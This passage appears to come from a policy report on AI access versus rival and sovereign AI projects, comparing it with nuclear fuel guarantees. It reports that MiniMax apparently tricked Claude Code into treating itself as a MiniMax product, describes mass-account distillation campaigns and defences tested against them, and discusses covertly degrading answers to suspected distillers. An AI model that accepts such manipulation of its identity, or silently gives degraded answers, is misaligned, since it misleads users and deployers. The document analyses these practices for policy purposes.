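A rival can easily collect the data it needs for distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. But AI companies use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so distillation saves a smaller share of a whole project's cost than of one run's. If the final run makes up a quarter of a project's cost and distillation cuts that run's cost by three quarters, the project costs about 19 per cent less, which is still more than the one-eighth saving that mattered in the worked example.

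Distillation is much better for catching up than for leading. A student model can't start learning from a teacher model until the teacher exists, and the teacher's owner keeps working while the student trains. Distillation will therefore get a builder only part of the way to matching the supplier's best system. It is far more helpful to builders that would be content with an unrestricted system a few months behind, including many governments that mainly want independence.

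Cutting off distillation might not stop the companies that already do it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary, because China could develop its own industry for writing training data and its largest technology companies already have plenty of data. It expects the independent laboratories to be hurt most.

### Help from AI assistants, trained staff and local machines

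A builder can also use AI to build AI. The American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to generate, analyse and refine code for its internal software. MiniMax also tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This is the clearest direct evidence of an AI assistant helping a rival developer, but it doesn't show how much time or money MiniMax saved.

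This kind of leakage may be harder to stop than distillation, which takes a large volume of answers. A few hundred engineers using a good programming assistant look like any other software company. The help might also raise a project's chance of success, which affects the decision to build as much as the project's cost does. If access raised the builder's chance in the worked example from 50 to 60 per cent, success would be worth more on average (42) than the project costs (40), even with unconditional access to fall back on.

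The supplier gets the same help and more of it. Epoch AI expects companies with the most computing power to be able to run more copies of the best AI on their own research, which could widen their lead even if rivals have access. In April 2026 it described the gains from using AI this way as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing". If these gains grow, a customer with capped access will find it easier to build a system of any given ability but harder to reach the frontier.

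Access also gives a country more skilled engineers. A health ministry that uses the supplier's system needs engineers to adapt it, test it and run the computers that support it. They learn little about large training runs, because the supplier does those, but they would be useful to a national project and might argue for one. If the supplier has put machines inside the country as protection against a cut-off, the country also has a secure building, a power connection and staff who know how to run advanced chips.

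### Did civil nuclear help lead to bombs?

Nuclear suppliers have faced this problem since the 1940s. A country that learns to run reactors gains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium. Political scientists disagree about whether suppliers' help has made countries more likely to seek weapons, partly because their studies cover different kinds of help.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that peaceful nuclear cooperation made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, had this effect. His data, which he also used in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, cover more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

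Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examined a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which covers help with the hardest steps towards a weapon, such as making bomb material. It too found a link with proliferation. Kroenig was one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

The main difficulty with any such finding is telling cause from effect. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements that bring it reactors and training, so the ambition could lead to the agreements rather than result from them. Brazil, for example, had bought experimental centrifuges two decades before its large deal with West Germany. Statistical controls for a country's wealth or its enemies help, but they can't fully account for what its leaders privately intended.

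Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. Those that had a weapons programme were not significantly more likely to finish it. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but argues that they also bring political restraints. A reactor programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and gives them sites and purchases to watch. It also gives the country more nuclear trade to lose if sanctions are imposed.

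These results are compatible. Fuhrmann and Miller compared different groups of countries, since a country can sign many cooperation agreements without building a power reactor. Because few countries have sought nuclear weapons, a moderate effect of power reactors could also be real without being statistically significant. The safest conclusion seems to be that help with the sensitive steps is dangerous, and that ordinary reactor programmes are much less dangerous when someone monitors them.

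Supplying capped AI is in one way safer than supplying a power reactor, because the supplier keeps the machinery and the customer receives only its output, as with imported electricity. But unlike electricity, an AI system's answers can be used to train another AI system and can explain how to build one. Miller's restraints also came largely from governments that had spent decades trying to keep civil programmes from turning into military ones, so an AI supplier would have to arrange the monitoring and the threatened loss of access itself.

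### When a narrower gap makes a race more dangerous

Leakage that brings a rival closer can also change how carefully both sides behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels. In every period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The more capable the version, the better that state's chance of winning, but the higher the risk of a disaster for both sides. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without risk of disaster.

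The result depends on how capable the trailing state is and on how bad it would be for a state if its rival won, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely. When enmity is high and the trailing state is not far behind, it cuts corners on safety to gain an advantage, and the danger falls if it catches up.

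A simplified example shows why. Suppose the trailing state has one last chance to deploy before the leader is certain to win. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of 0.6. If the state deploys, it has a 5 per cent chance of winning and a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise, it is defeated without a disaster. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.67, which is worse than the 0.6 from defeat, so it waits. Now suppose that leakage raises its chance of winning to 25 per cent while the risk of disaster stays the same. Its expected loss from deploying falls to 0.55, so it deploys. If defeat counted as a loss of only 0.3, it would wait in both cases.

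If Epoch AI is right that distillation brings a builder close to the frontier but not level with it, then distillation puts a hostile rival in the most dangerous position in the model. An ally that gained as much would have less reason to gamble, so a supplier should worry more about a given amount of leakage to a rival great power than to an ally such as Belgium.

The model is a limited guide to access because it assumes that both states can see each other's progress, that a shared disaster is worse than defeat, and that progress costs nothing. The last assumption means it can't show whether a state would pay to start a project. Its results also describe the safest way the race could go, and real states might do worse. Sharing safety research instead of access wouldn't avoid the problem, because making a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy versions they otherwise wouldn't.

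### Reducing leakage and what it costs customers

A supplier only needs to stop customers from extracting what they couldn't get elsewhere. Lambert notes that developers of fully open models have often found the strongest models hard to use as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model may work best. A builder can distil from a downloaded model without needing anyone's permission. Withholding the newest model may therefore reduce the value of access more than it reduces leakage, although it delays rivals that want the newest skills. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

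Suppliers can also change the answers that customers see. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of doing this. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a smaller Qwen model trained on 10,000 answers. Some of the results are below.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Teacher's maths score, as customers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
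| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that did much harm to the student model, and it did so only in mathematics. It also ruined the service for anyone who wanted help with mathematics. A commercial system would lose less of its usefulness, because it can hide its reasoning and show a summary. But customers would still find the answers harder to check, which matters to a doctor or a regulator. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still learned something useful from the summaries that commercial models provide. It also found that concentrating a student's training on the most instructive answers raised its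 accuracy by about half against the best existing defences.

The American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Jiang's results suggest that this would achieve little unless the alterations were severe, though both models tested came from the same family and other pairs might behave differently. Altering responses this way in an offer to governments would also repeat the mistake of Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, so the supplier should refuse suspected distillers openly.

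Limits on how much each customer can use work badly too. One campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved at least 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts over about 45 days. That is roughly 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily match. If a government gave access to 100,000 civil servants who each made ten requests a day, they would reach the same total in 29 working days of ordinary use. To find a distillation campaign in that traffic, the supplier would have to look at what people were asking and compare patterns across accounts, clouds and resellers. Governments would have to accept less privacy, which those with secrets to protect would be least willing to do.

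Selling finished services, such as Claude Security's code scans, gives a rival less to learn from than selling direct access to a model, because the rival sees a much narrower range of answers. A finished service may be all a tax office or a clinic needs. But a software company or a university would lose the freedom to find uses the supplier hadn't thought of, and that freedom is a large part of general AI's value.

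Some distillation may be worth allowing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of abilities. A supplier could let customers train small models on its outputs, for a local language or for a clinic with a poor internet connection, but forbid them to train larger ones that way. This would give countries models of their own with little risk of creating a frontier rival. The supplier would still need to exclude narrow skills that are dangerous in themselves, since those are the easiest to copy into a small model.

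## Counting the enrichment programmes: did fuel guarantees prevent any?

Between 2009 and 2011 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved two reserves of enriched uranium and a British scheme to stop governments from blocking fuel exports. Supporters hoped that countries confident of their fuel supply would not build enrichment plants. No country is known to have given up a plant because of these guarantees. Most countries with reactors had bought fuel for decades without trying to enrich uranium, and most of the countries that did enrich it wanted something besides fuel.

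### What the guarantees offer

Russia's reserve, at Angarsk in Siberia, opened in December 2010. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with, enriched to between 2 and 4.95 per cent. Harvey estimates in *From Theory to Reality* that this is enough for two full loads of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. A country whose supply stops for political reasons can apply to the head of the IAEA, who decides whether to release the uranium. The decision does not go to the IAEA's board because the government that cut off the supply might have a seat on it, Anton Khlopkov explains in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a collection edited by Yudin (2011). Russia pays for the storage, and the recipient pays the market price for the uranium.

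The IAEA owns the second reserve, which is in Kazakhstan and holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. The IAEA completed the stock in December 2019, 13 years after the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposed it. The investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million through NTI, and governments promised about $100 million more. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for any of the fuel.

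Under the British scheme, approved in March 2011, a supplier's government promises in advance to license exports to a particular country as long as the IAEA certifies that the country is meeting its obligations. The scheme involves no stock. Harvey points out that no court could punish a government for breaking the promise, but that the IAEA's certificate would make a refusal look purely political. The United States also has its own reserve, which the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* puts at about 230 tonnes, or six reloads for a large reactor.

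To use either IAEA-approved reserve, a country without nuclear weapons must let inspectors check all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA must have found no sign that the country has diverted material, and the agency's board must not be considering any dispute about inspections there. The recipient may not enrich the uranium further, or reprocess the spent fuel, without the IAEA's consent. The British scheme has similar rules and also requires membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none of the three schemes requires a country to give up enrichment.

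Russia also set up a shared enrichment centre at Angarsk in 2007. Foreign partners own shares in it and can buy enrichment from an existing Russian plant, but they get no access to the technology. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each took or was due to take a 10 per cent share, which carried a right to 60,000 separative work units a year. A large reactor needs about 100,000 a year, and Ukraine had 15 reactors, so its share would have met only a small part of its needs. By February 2011 the centre had made one delivery, to a customer it did not name.

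### Why the guarantees ask for so little

Early proposals for fuel guarantees demanded much more. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at a reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Exporters would also refuse to sell the technology to any country that did not already have a working plant. Many countries without nuclear weapons saw this as an attempt to take away a right the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given them. The proposal would also have extended the treaty's two-tier system to civilian technology.

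A draft of the agreement for Russia's shared centre also excluded countries with enrichment plants. Khlopkov reports that Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine were among those unwilling to give up the right to enrich. Kazakhstan was Russia's founding partner in the centre, and neither Canada nor Australia opposed non-proliferation. The negotiators removed the condition shortly before the signing. Harvey describes the centre as open only to countries without enrichment, but the signed agreement just gives them priority.

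Removing the condition did not end the objections. In June 2009 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, told the IAEA's board that no guarantee should be designed to discourage countries from developing their own fuel cycle. The group also made practical criticisms in its statement, which is reprinted in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2010). A reactor runs on finished fuel assemblies, whose designs often belong to the company that built the reactor, so a country could receive enriched uranium and still be unable to use it. A supplier could also claim it had stopped deliveries for commercial reasons, which the reserves do not cover.

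The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries, many of them also in the Group of 77, took the same position in 2010. It said that peaceful nuclear work should not be discouraged on the grounds that it was "sensitive". A South African ambassador put the suspicion more bluntly at a seminar in 2009, quoting an argument that the five recognised nuclear powers also controlled most of the legitimate nuclear market, and asking why only a few countries should sell fuel if it was profitable.

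Because these countries had many seats on the IAEA's board, the guarantees needed their votes or at least their tolerance. The board approved the Angarsk reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. A year later it approved the IAEA's own reserve by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions, after the agency's staff repeated in writing that no country would lose the right to enrich uranium.

This made the guarantees politically acceptable but weaker as deterrents. A country that builds an enrichment plant remains eligible for the reserves, so the guarantees can work only by removing its reason to build one. An AI supplier that wants every country's support for its offer may have to make the same concession, especially if the countries it hopes to restrain help write the rules.

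### Who built enrichment plants, and why

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists 241 uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. A later version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), lists 253. In 22 of the 31 countries, at least one plant had a military purpose, and 21 countries built at least one in secret. Some secret plants may still be missing from the list.

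Those totals include reprocessing and laboratory experiments. The table below covers only countries that built, or tried to build, an enrichment plant beyond laboratory scale. Yudin counted 12 countries with enrichment capabilities in 2010, and the table adds Argentina, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and South Africa. It leaves out Israel, whose reported enrichment work is poorly documented. The dates are approximate, and the motives are the ones historians usually emphasise.

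| Country | First plant | Could it buy fuel for power reactors? | Main motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union | 1940s | Had no power reactors | Weapons |
| Britain | 1950s | Its power reactors did not need enriched fuel | Weapons |
| China | 1960s | Had no power reactors | Weapons |
| France | 1960s | Yes | Weapons |
| West Germany, Netherlands | 1970s | Yes | Secure supply, exports |
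| South Africa | 1970s | Yes, at first | Exports, then weapons |
| Japan | 1970s | Yes | Energy independence |
| Pakistan | Around 1980 | Its power reactor did not need enriched fuel | Weapons |
| Argentina | 1980s | Its power reactors did not need enriched fuel | Research fuel, prestige, rivalry with Brazil |
| Brazil | 1980s | Yes | Submarines, independence, rivalry with Argentina |
| India | 1980s | Yes | Submarines, possibly weapons |
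| Iraq | Around 1990 | Had no power reactors | Weapons |
| Libya | Around 2000, never completed | Had no power reactors | Weapons |
| Iran | 2000s | Yes, from Russia | Disputed |
| North Korea | By 2010 | Had no power reactors | Weapons |

Of the 17 countries, eight could buy fuel for power reactors when they started enriching uranium, and the other nine had no power reactor that needed enriched fuel. So no country started because it had a power reactor it could not fuel. South Africa came closest with its second enrichment plant, which it built to supply the Koeberg power station after the United States refused to deliver fuel in the late 1970s. But South Africa already had a smaller plant, which made material for its bombs, and it started Koeberg with fuel bought through brokers in Europe.

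Weapons were the main motive in nine of the 17 cases, and fuel was of little use to those governments. SIPRI estimates that Pakistan has produced about 5.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in total, and it reports estimates that North Korea could have accumulated between 300 and 1,700 kilograms by the start of 2024.

An enrichment plant's size is a clue to its purpose. The WISE Uranium Project lists a capacity of 3.5 million separative work units a year for Germany's plant at Gronau, enough for about 35 large reactors. It lists 4,500 units for India's plant, less than 5 per cent of what one large reactor needs, and 11,500 for Iran's at Natanz, about 12 per cent. But enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes only about 5,000 units. A plant that is almost useless for generating electricity can therefore still be very important to a country's armed forces. The same could be true of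 a small AI system that a state builds only for military uses.

Argentina is the best example for the view that denying fuel leads to enrichment. Its power reactors ran on natural uranium, but its research reactors needed enriched fuel from the United States, which stopped supplying it under the 1978 Non-Proliferation Act. Argentina secretly began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu that year and announced it in 1983, and its officials blamed the American refusal. Argentina had other reasons, including prestige and Brazil's nuclear ambitions, but its decision to enrich did directly follow a real fuel shortage. The modern fuel reserves would not have prevented this, because research reactors typically use uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent or more, and the reserves hold nothing above 4.95 per cent.

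Cheap foreign fuel alone was unlikely to stop a country from building an enrichment plant if it wanted independence. Yudin notes that fuel makes up only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Suppose that enrichment accounts for 2 per cent of that cost, and that enriching uranium in a small national plant costs three times as much as buying the service abroad. Electricity then costs 4 per cent more, which a government might willingly pay for security. Building a frontier AI system is a much larger part of the cost of using one, so a cheap foreign service should discourage AI projects more than cheap fuel discouraged enrichment plants.

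### Iran

Suppliers made their most generous fuel offers to Iran. Under the shah, it planned to build more than 20 power reactors. In the mid-1970s it lent France about $1 billion for the Eurodif enrichment plant and took an indirect 10 per cent stake, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the reactors and stopped paying. It later asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991. Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant, though Yudin still listed it as an owner of Eurodif in 2010.

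Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they cannot rely on foreigners. Iran had broken its own contracts and had no working power reactor to fuel, which weakens their argument. But the episode did show that owning part of a plant gives little security when another government controls the building. A country offered shares in an international AI project would have good reason to ask where the project's computers would be.

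Iran began working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and bought designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, was then unfinished, and Iraq was bombing it. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management*, notes that Iran developed centrifuge enrichment for more than 20 years without the IAEA detecting it. Iran says it kept the work secret because the United States would have blocked its purchases. That is plausible, since the United States did block other nuclear sales to Iran, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also had a nuclear weapons programme until 2003.

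Russia agreed in 1995 to finish building Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. In 2005 it also agreed to supply the station's fuel and take back the spent fuel so that Iran could not extract plutonium from it. The first fuel arrived in December 2007, and the station began supplying electricity in 2011. Iran's only power reactor had a foreign fuel supplier, and the enrichment plant at Natanz was too small to replace that supply.

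In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran assured fuel and help with civil nuclear power if it gave up making its own fuel. Iran rejected the offer within days. Russia then proposed enriching uranium jointly with Iran on Russian territory. In June 2006 the three European countries, joined by China, Russia and the United States, offered help with new reactors, a partnership in a Russian enrichment plant and a fuel reserve for Iran alone, holding up to five years' supply. This would have been a better guarantee than any of the later fuel reserves. Iran would not suspend enrichment, and the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

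The offers were an imperfect test of whether fuel can deter a project, because Iran had already built much of its programme and would have had to stop using it. The proposals also did little about the possibility of an American attack, which may have worried Iran's leaders far more than a fuel shortage. President Ahmadinejad had made a counter-offer in September 2005, inviting foreign companies to become partners in enrichment inside Iran. This would have helped other countries monitor the programme but left Iran with the plant.

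By 2009 Iran was running out of fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent for a research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes. Foreign powers offered to supply more if Iran sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. The deal collapsed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent itself, citing the reactor. It is hard to tell how much the shortage motivated Iran and how much it served as an excuse, but Iran had that excuse because foreign powers refused to sell the fuel unconditionally. As with Argentina, the low-enriched fuel reserves could not have helped.

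In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and with far fewer centrifuges, in return for relief from sanctions. So the agreement that did most to restrain the programme relied mainly on lifting sanctions and letting Iran keep some of its centrifuges. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In 2021 Iran started enriching to 60 per cent, a level no power reactor needs.

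Negotiators returned to the idea of a shared plant in 2025, almost two decades after the Gulf states proposed a Middle Eastern enrichment consortium, perhaps based in a neutral country. In talks mediated by Oman, the United States reportedly suggested a regional consortium that would enrich uranium under international inspection. The two sides disagreed mainly about location. The United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end eventually, while Iran would consider a consortium only if enrichment continued on its own soil. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal in early June.

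Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. United Nations sanctions returned in September.

Across these 20 years, Iran kept refusing to give up the plant in exchange for a supply of fuel, even when the offer included a stake in a foreign plant. This was most likely because Iran valued being able to enrich uranium itself, whether for pride, bargaining power or the option of a bomb. A better guarantee of AI access would not be enough for AI builders with similar motives. They would want concessions on whatever made them value their own system, and might agree to limit it more readily than to give it up.

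### Why other reactor countries did not enrich

At the end of 2025, 31 countries had working power reactors, and 18 of them had never built an enrichment plant. But many of the 18 had reasons besides access to fuel not to build one, so the count is not strong evidence that access prevents enrichment.

| Countries | What helps to explain their choice |
|---|---|
| Canada, Romania | Their power reactors run on natural uranium |
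| Armenia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine | Moscow supplied their reactors and fuel, and for decades dominated most of their governments |
| Belgium, Spain | American protection, and shares in Eurodif |
| South Korea | American protection and pressure |
| United Arab Emirates | Its 2009 promise to the United States |
| Finland, Mexico, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland | They could buy fuel, and were freer to choose |

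American pressure discouraged enrichment, and in the 1970s it also helped to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant and made Taiwan abandon reprocessing work that could have led to a bomb. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection, which was much more valuable to them than fuel. An American AI supplier would have similar influence over allies, but using it would make the offer of AI access more coercive.

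The most encouraging cases are Sweden and Switzerland. Both had the engineers to attempt enrichment, considered nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and belonged to no military alliance at the time, yet they bought their fuel. Some historians think cheap American fuel and reactor technology helped draw Sweden away from domestic reactors that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Access seems to have worked best on a country that was still undecided about weapons. But this was ordinary commercial access, which began half a century before the reserves opened.

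The expense and difficulty of enrichment, together with a slump in the nuclear market, also deterred many countries in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exporters agreed to restrict sales of enrichment equipment. A country that could have bought an enrichment plant cheaply might have been less satisfied with foreign fuel.

### How much the guarantees could have added

Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had stayed roughly constant since the early 1970s. Since the 1980s, only Iran had started an enrichment programme even partly to fuel power reactors. So when the Angarsk reserve opened in 2010, the programmes it was meant to prevent were already very rare. No new country is known to have built a plant since then, but that would probably have been true without the reserve.

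The guarantees have also had few chances to influence a country's decision. Only Iran, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates started their first power reactors between 2011 and 2025. Iran already had enrichment, Belarus bought its reactor and fuel from Russia, and the Emirates had promised not to enrich before either reserve existed. South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept seeking the right to enrich after the reserves opened, which suggests that the guarantees did not address all their concerns.

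Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, observed in 2009 that no country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of a country's nuclear material under inspection, had ever had to shut a power reactor because someone denied it fuel. The United States did interrupt India's fuel supply for the Tarapur power station, but India had no such agreement, and it kept the station running anyway. Goldschmidt added that many utilities still remembered the 1970s, when a uranium cartel operated and the United States stopped taking new orders, but that suppliers now competed. He also noted that every proposal for a shared plant had come from countries that sold fuel rather than those that bought it.

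A guarantee adds little to a supply that is already reliable. In the earlier worked example, access was worth 30 to the builder, minus 50 times the chance of a cut-off. A perfect guarantee raises the value of access from 29 to 30 if that chance is 2 per cent, and from 20 to 30 if it is 20 per cent. Buyers of nuclear fuel in 2010 were probably much closer to the first case. Foreign customers of American AI companies may be closer to the second, since they lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. The disappointing record of fuel reserves is therefore a poor reason to dismiss guarantees for AI.

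The nuclear market faced a harder test in Ukraine. Russia had supplied most of Ukraine's nuclear fuel and was its partner in the Angarsk centre. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse, which had begun making fuel assemblies for Ukraine's Soviet-designed reactors years earlier. As the Group of 77 had warned, enriched uranium alone would not have been enough, because Ukraine also needed a manufacturer that could make the right assemblies. The Russian, American and IAEA reserves were also small, and together would have refuelled Ukraine's 15 reactors only about once.

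The war has also made other countries less confident in the fuel market. RSIS (2026) reports that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Some countries are considering enriching their own uranium to guard against shortages. One of the two IAEA-approved reserves is in Russia, so it does little to reassure a country worried about Russian supply. A fuel guarantee, like a backup copy of an AI model, is most useful when its backer is unlikely to be involved in the dispute that interrupts the supply.

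### Can a fuel bank succeed if nobody uses it?

Defenders of the IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) reply that it was never supposed to have many customers. Laura Holgate, who worked on the original proposal, said, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* argues that the reserve has done its job if it gives a country the confidence to decide against enrichment, even if that country then buys all its fuel on the market.

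This is a fair reply to anyone who measures success by the number of withdrawals, since a reserve can be worth having even if nobody draws on it. But it would also have gone unused if nobody had needed it, so the lack of customers can't settle the question. Better evidence would be a government that was seriously considering an enrichment plant, had no military reason for one, and dropped the idea because of the reserve. NTI names the Emirates as a supporter that chose to rely on the market, but the Emirates made that choice before the reserve existed.

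The reserves may have a more modest benefit. A country that can buy fuel and has a backup supply will find it harder to claim that it needs an enrichment plant to generate electricity. Yudin expected multilateral fuel schemes to help expose a government that wanted weapons, though not to dissuade it. The offers to Iran may have worked this way, since its refusals helped persuade other countries, including Russia and China, to support sanctions. A generous offer of AI access could likewise help show which builders mainly want to use AI and which want a system without limits. It would not be a reliable test, because a government with no plans to harm anyone may still refuse out of pride or distrust.

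Owning a plant can also bring influence that fuel does not. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, argues that countries able to make bomb material can gain leverage without building a bomb, if they can convince others that they are not about to build one. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are well placed to do this. Fuhrmann and Tkach earlier found that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants but no bomb were almost 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a military dispute, though they called the result preliminary. Iran failed to reassure others, and its plants attracted an attack. But a government that expects to be treated like Japan would still have a reason to enrich, even if a fuel bank guaranteed its supply.

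For countries that do mainly want electricity, Goldschmidt thought other offers would be more useful than a share in an enrichment plant. Suppliers could issue multi-year export licences, and neighbouring countries could buy fuel together to get better terms from several sellers. A supplier could also lease fuel and take it back once spent. The customer would then not have to store radioactive waste, a problem the market had largely left unsolved, and the plutonium would leave the country. When Goldschmidt was writing, only Russia could offer the whole service. An AI supplier might do better to look for a similar unmet need, such as protecting a small country's hospitals and power grid from cyber-attack, than to guarantee a service its customers already trust.

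## Checking the record of AI: who has built despite having access?

Since late 2022, people in most countries have been able to use the leading American models, often for free. Over the same period, governments have launched more and more AI projects of their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, counted one sovereign AI project outside the United States and China in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026).

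Very few of the 41 AI projects that governments started in the first half of 2026 aim at the frontier, so they are weaker evidence against the idea that access deters building than they first appear. About 80 per cent were for infrastructure such as data centres and another 5 per cent were for national datasets, which leaves about six new model projects. Governments can use a national data centre to run someone else's model just as well as to train their own.

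Many of the model projects adapt a foreign model. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by someone who helped compile the CNAS count, breaks down the 50 language-model projects known in January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 19 built on an open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. CNAS says all the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

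Access has little chance of stopping projects this small. In the earlier model, a project that costs 1 and has a 90 per cent chance of success goes ahead if it provides slightly more than 1.1 in value that access can't supply, whatever the unconditional offer. Switzerland's Apertus model is a good example. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus doesn't rival Claude or GPT, so a supplier worried about frontier projects has no reason to prevent it.

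CNAS reports that countries train models from scratch because they worry that foreign providers may cut them off. The number of such models has roughly doubled every year, so the worry was spreading well before the American order of June 2026. In February, CNAS (2026) described many national programmes as a hedge against Washington changing the rules. This explanation suits CNAS's argument that the United States should make access more predictable, but governments give much the same explanation.

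### South Korea aims higher

South Korea has moved furthest from a modest national model towards a frontier project. In June 2025 it began a competition to build a Korean model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three teams were left. The government was lending them chips that would cost about 120 billion won ($90 million) to rent for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

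The competition rewards usefulness as well as raw ability. Motif Technologies was eliminated in August although its model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 31 to 37 for the other three remaining entrants (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Officials said the model did less well on usability.

In October the government announced a second, much larger project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a planned equity investment of 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion would go to training data. Participating companies must match the state's money. The 4.7 trillion is in addition to 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in the 2027 budget, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). On 2 November, President Lee Jae-myung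 asked parliament to approve that budget.

Whether this is a frontier project is debatable. Its stated target is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The project's funding is also somewhat short. It will have about $7 billion if companies match the state won for won, but a projection cited in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the leading computing cluster of 2027 at $10.8 billion. Still, a state project that aims to stay within a few months of the frontier is close to what the supplier wanted to prevent.

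In explaining the project, Ryu Je-myung, the South Korean vice minister in charge, said the government and Korean companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase since the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said South Korea needed the project to respond to cyber threats and to solve problems nobody could solve before (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

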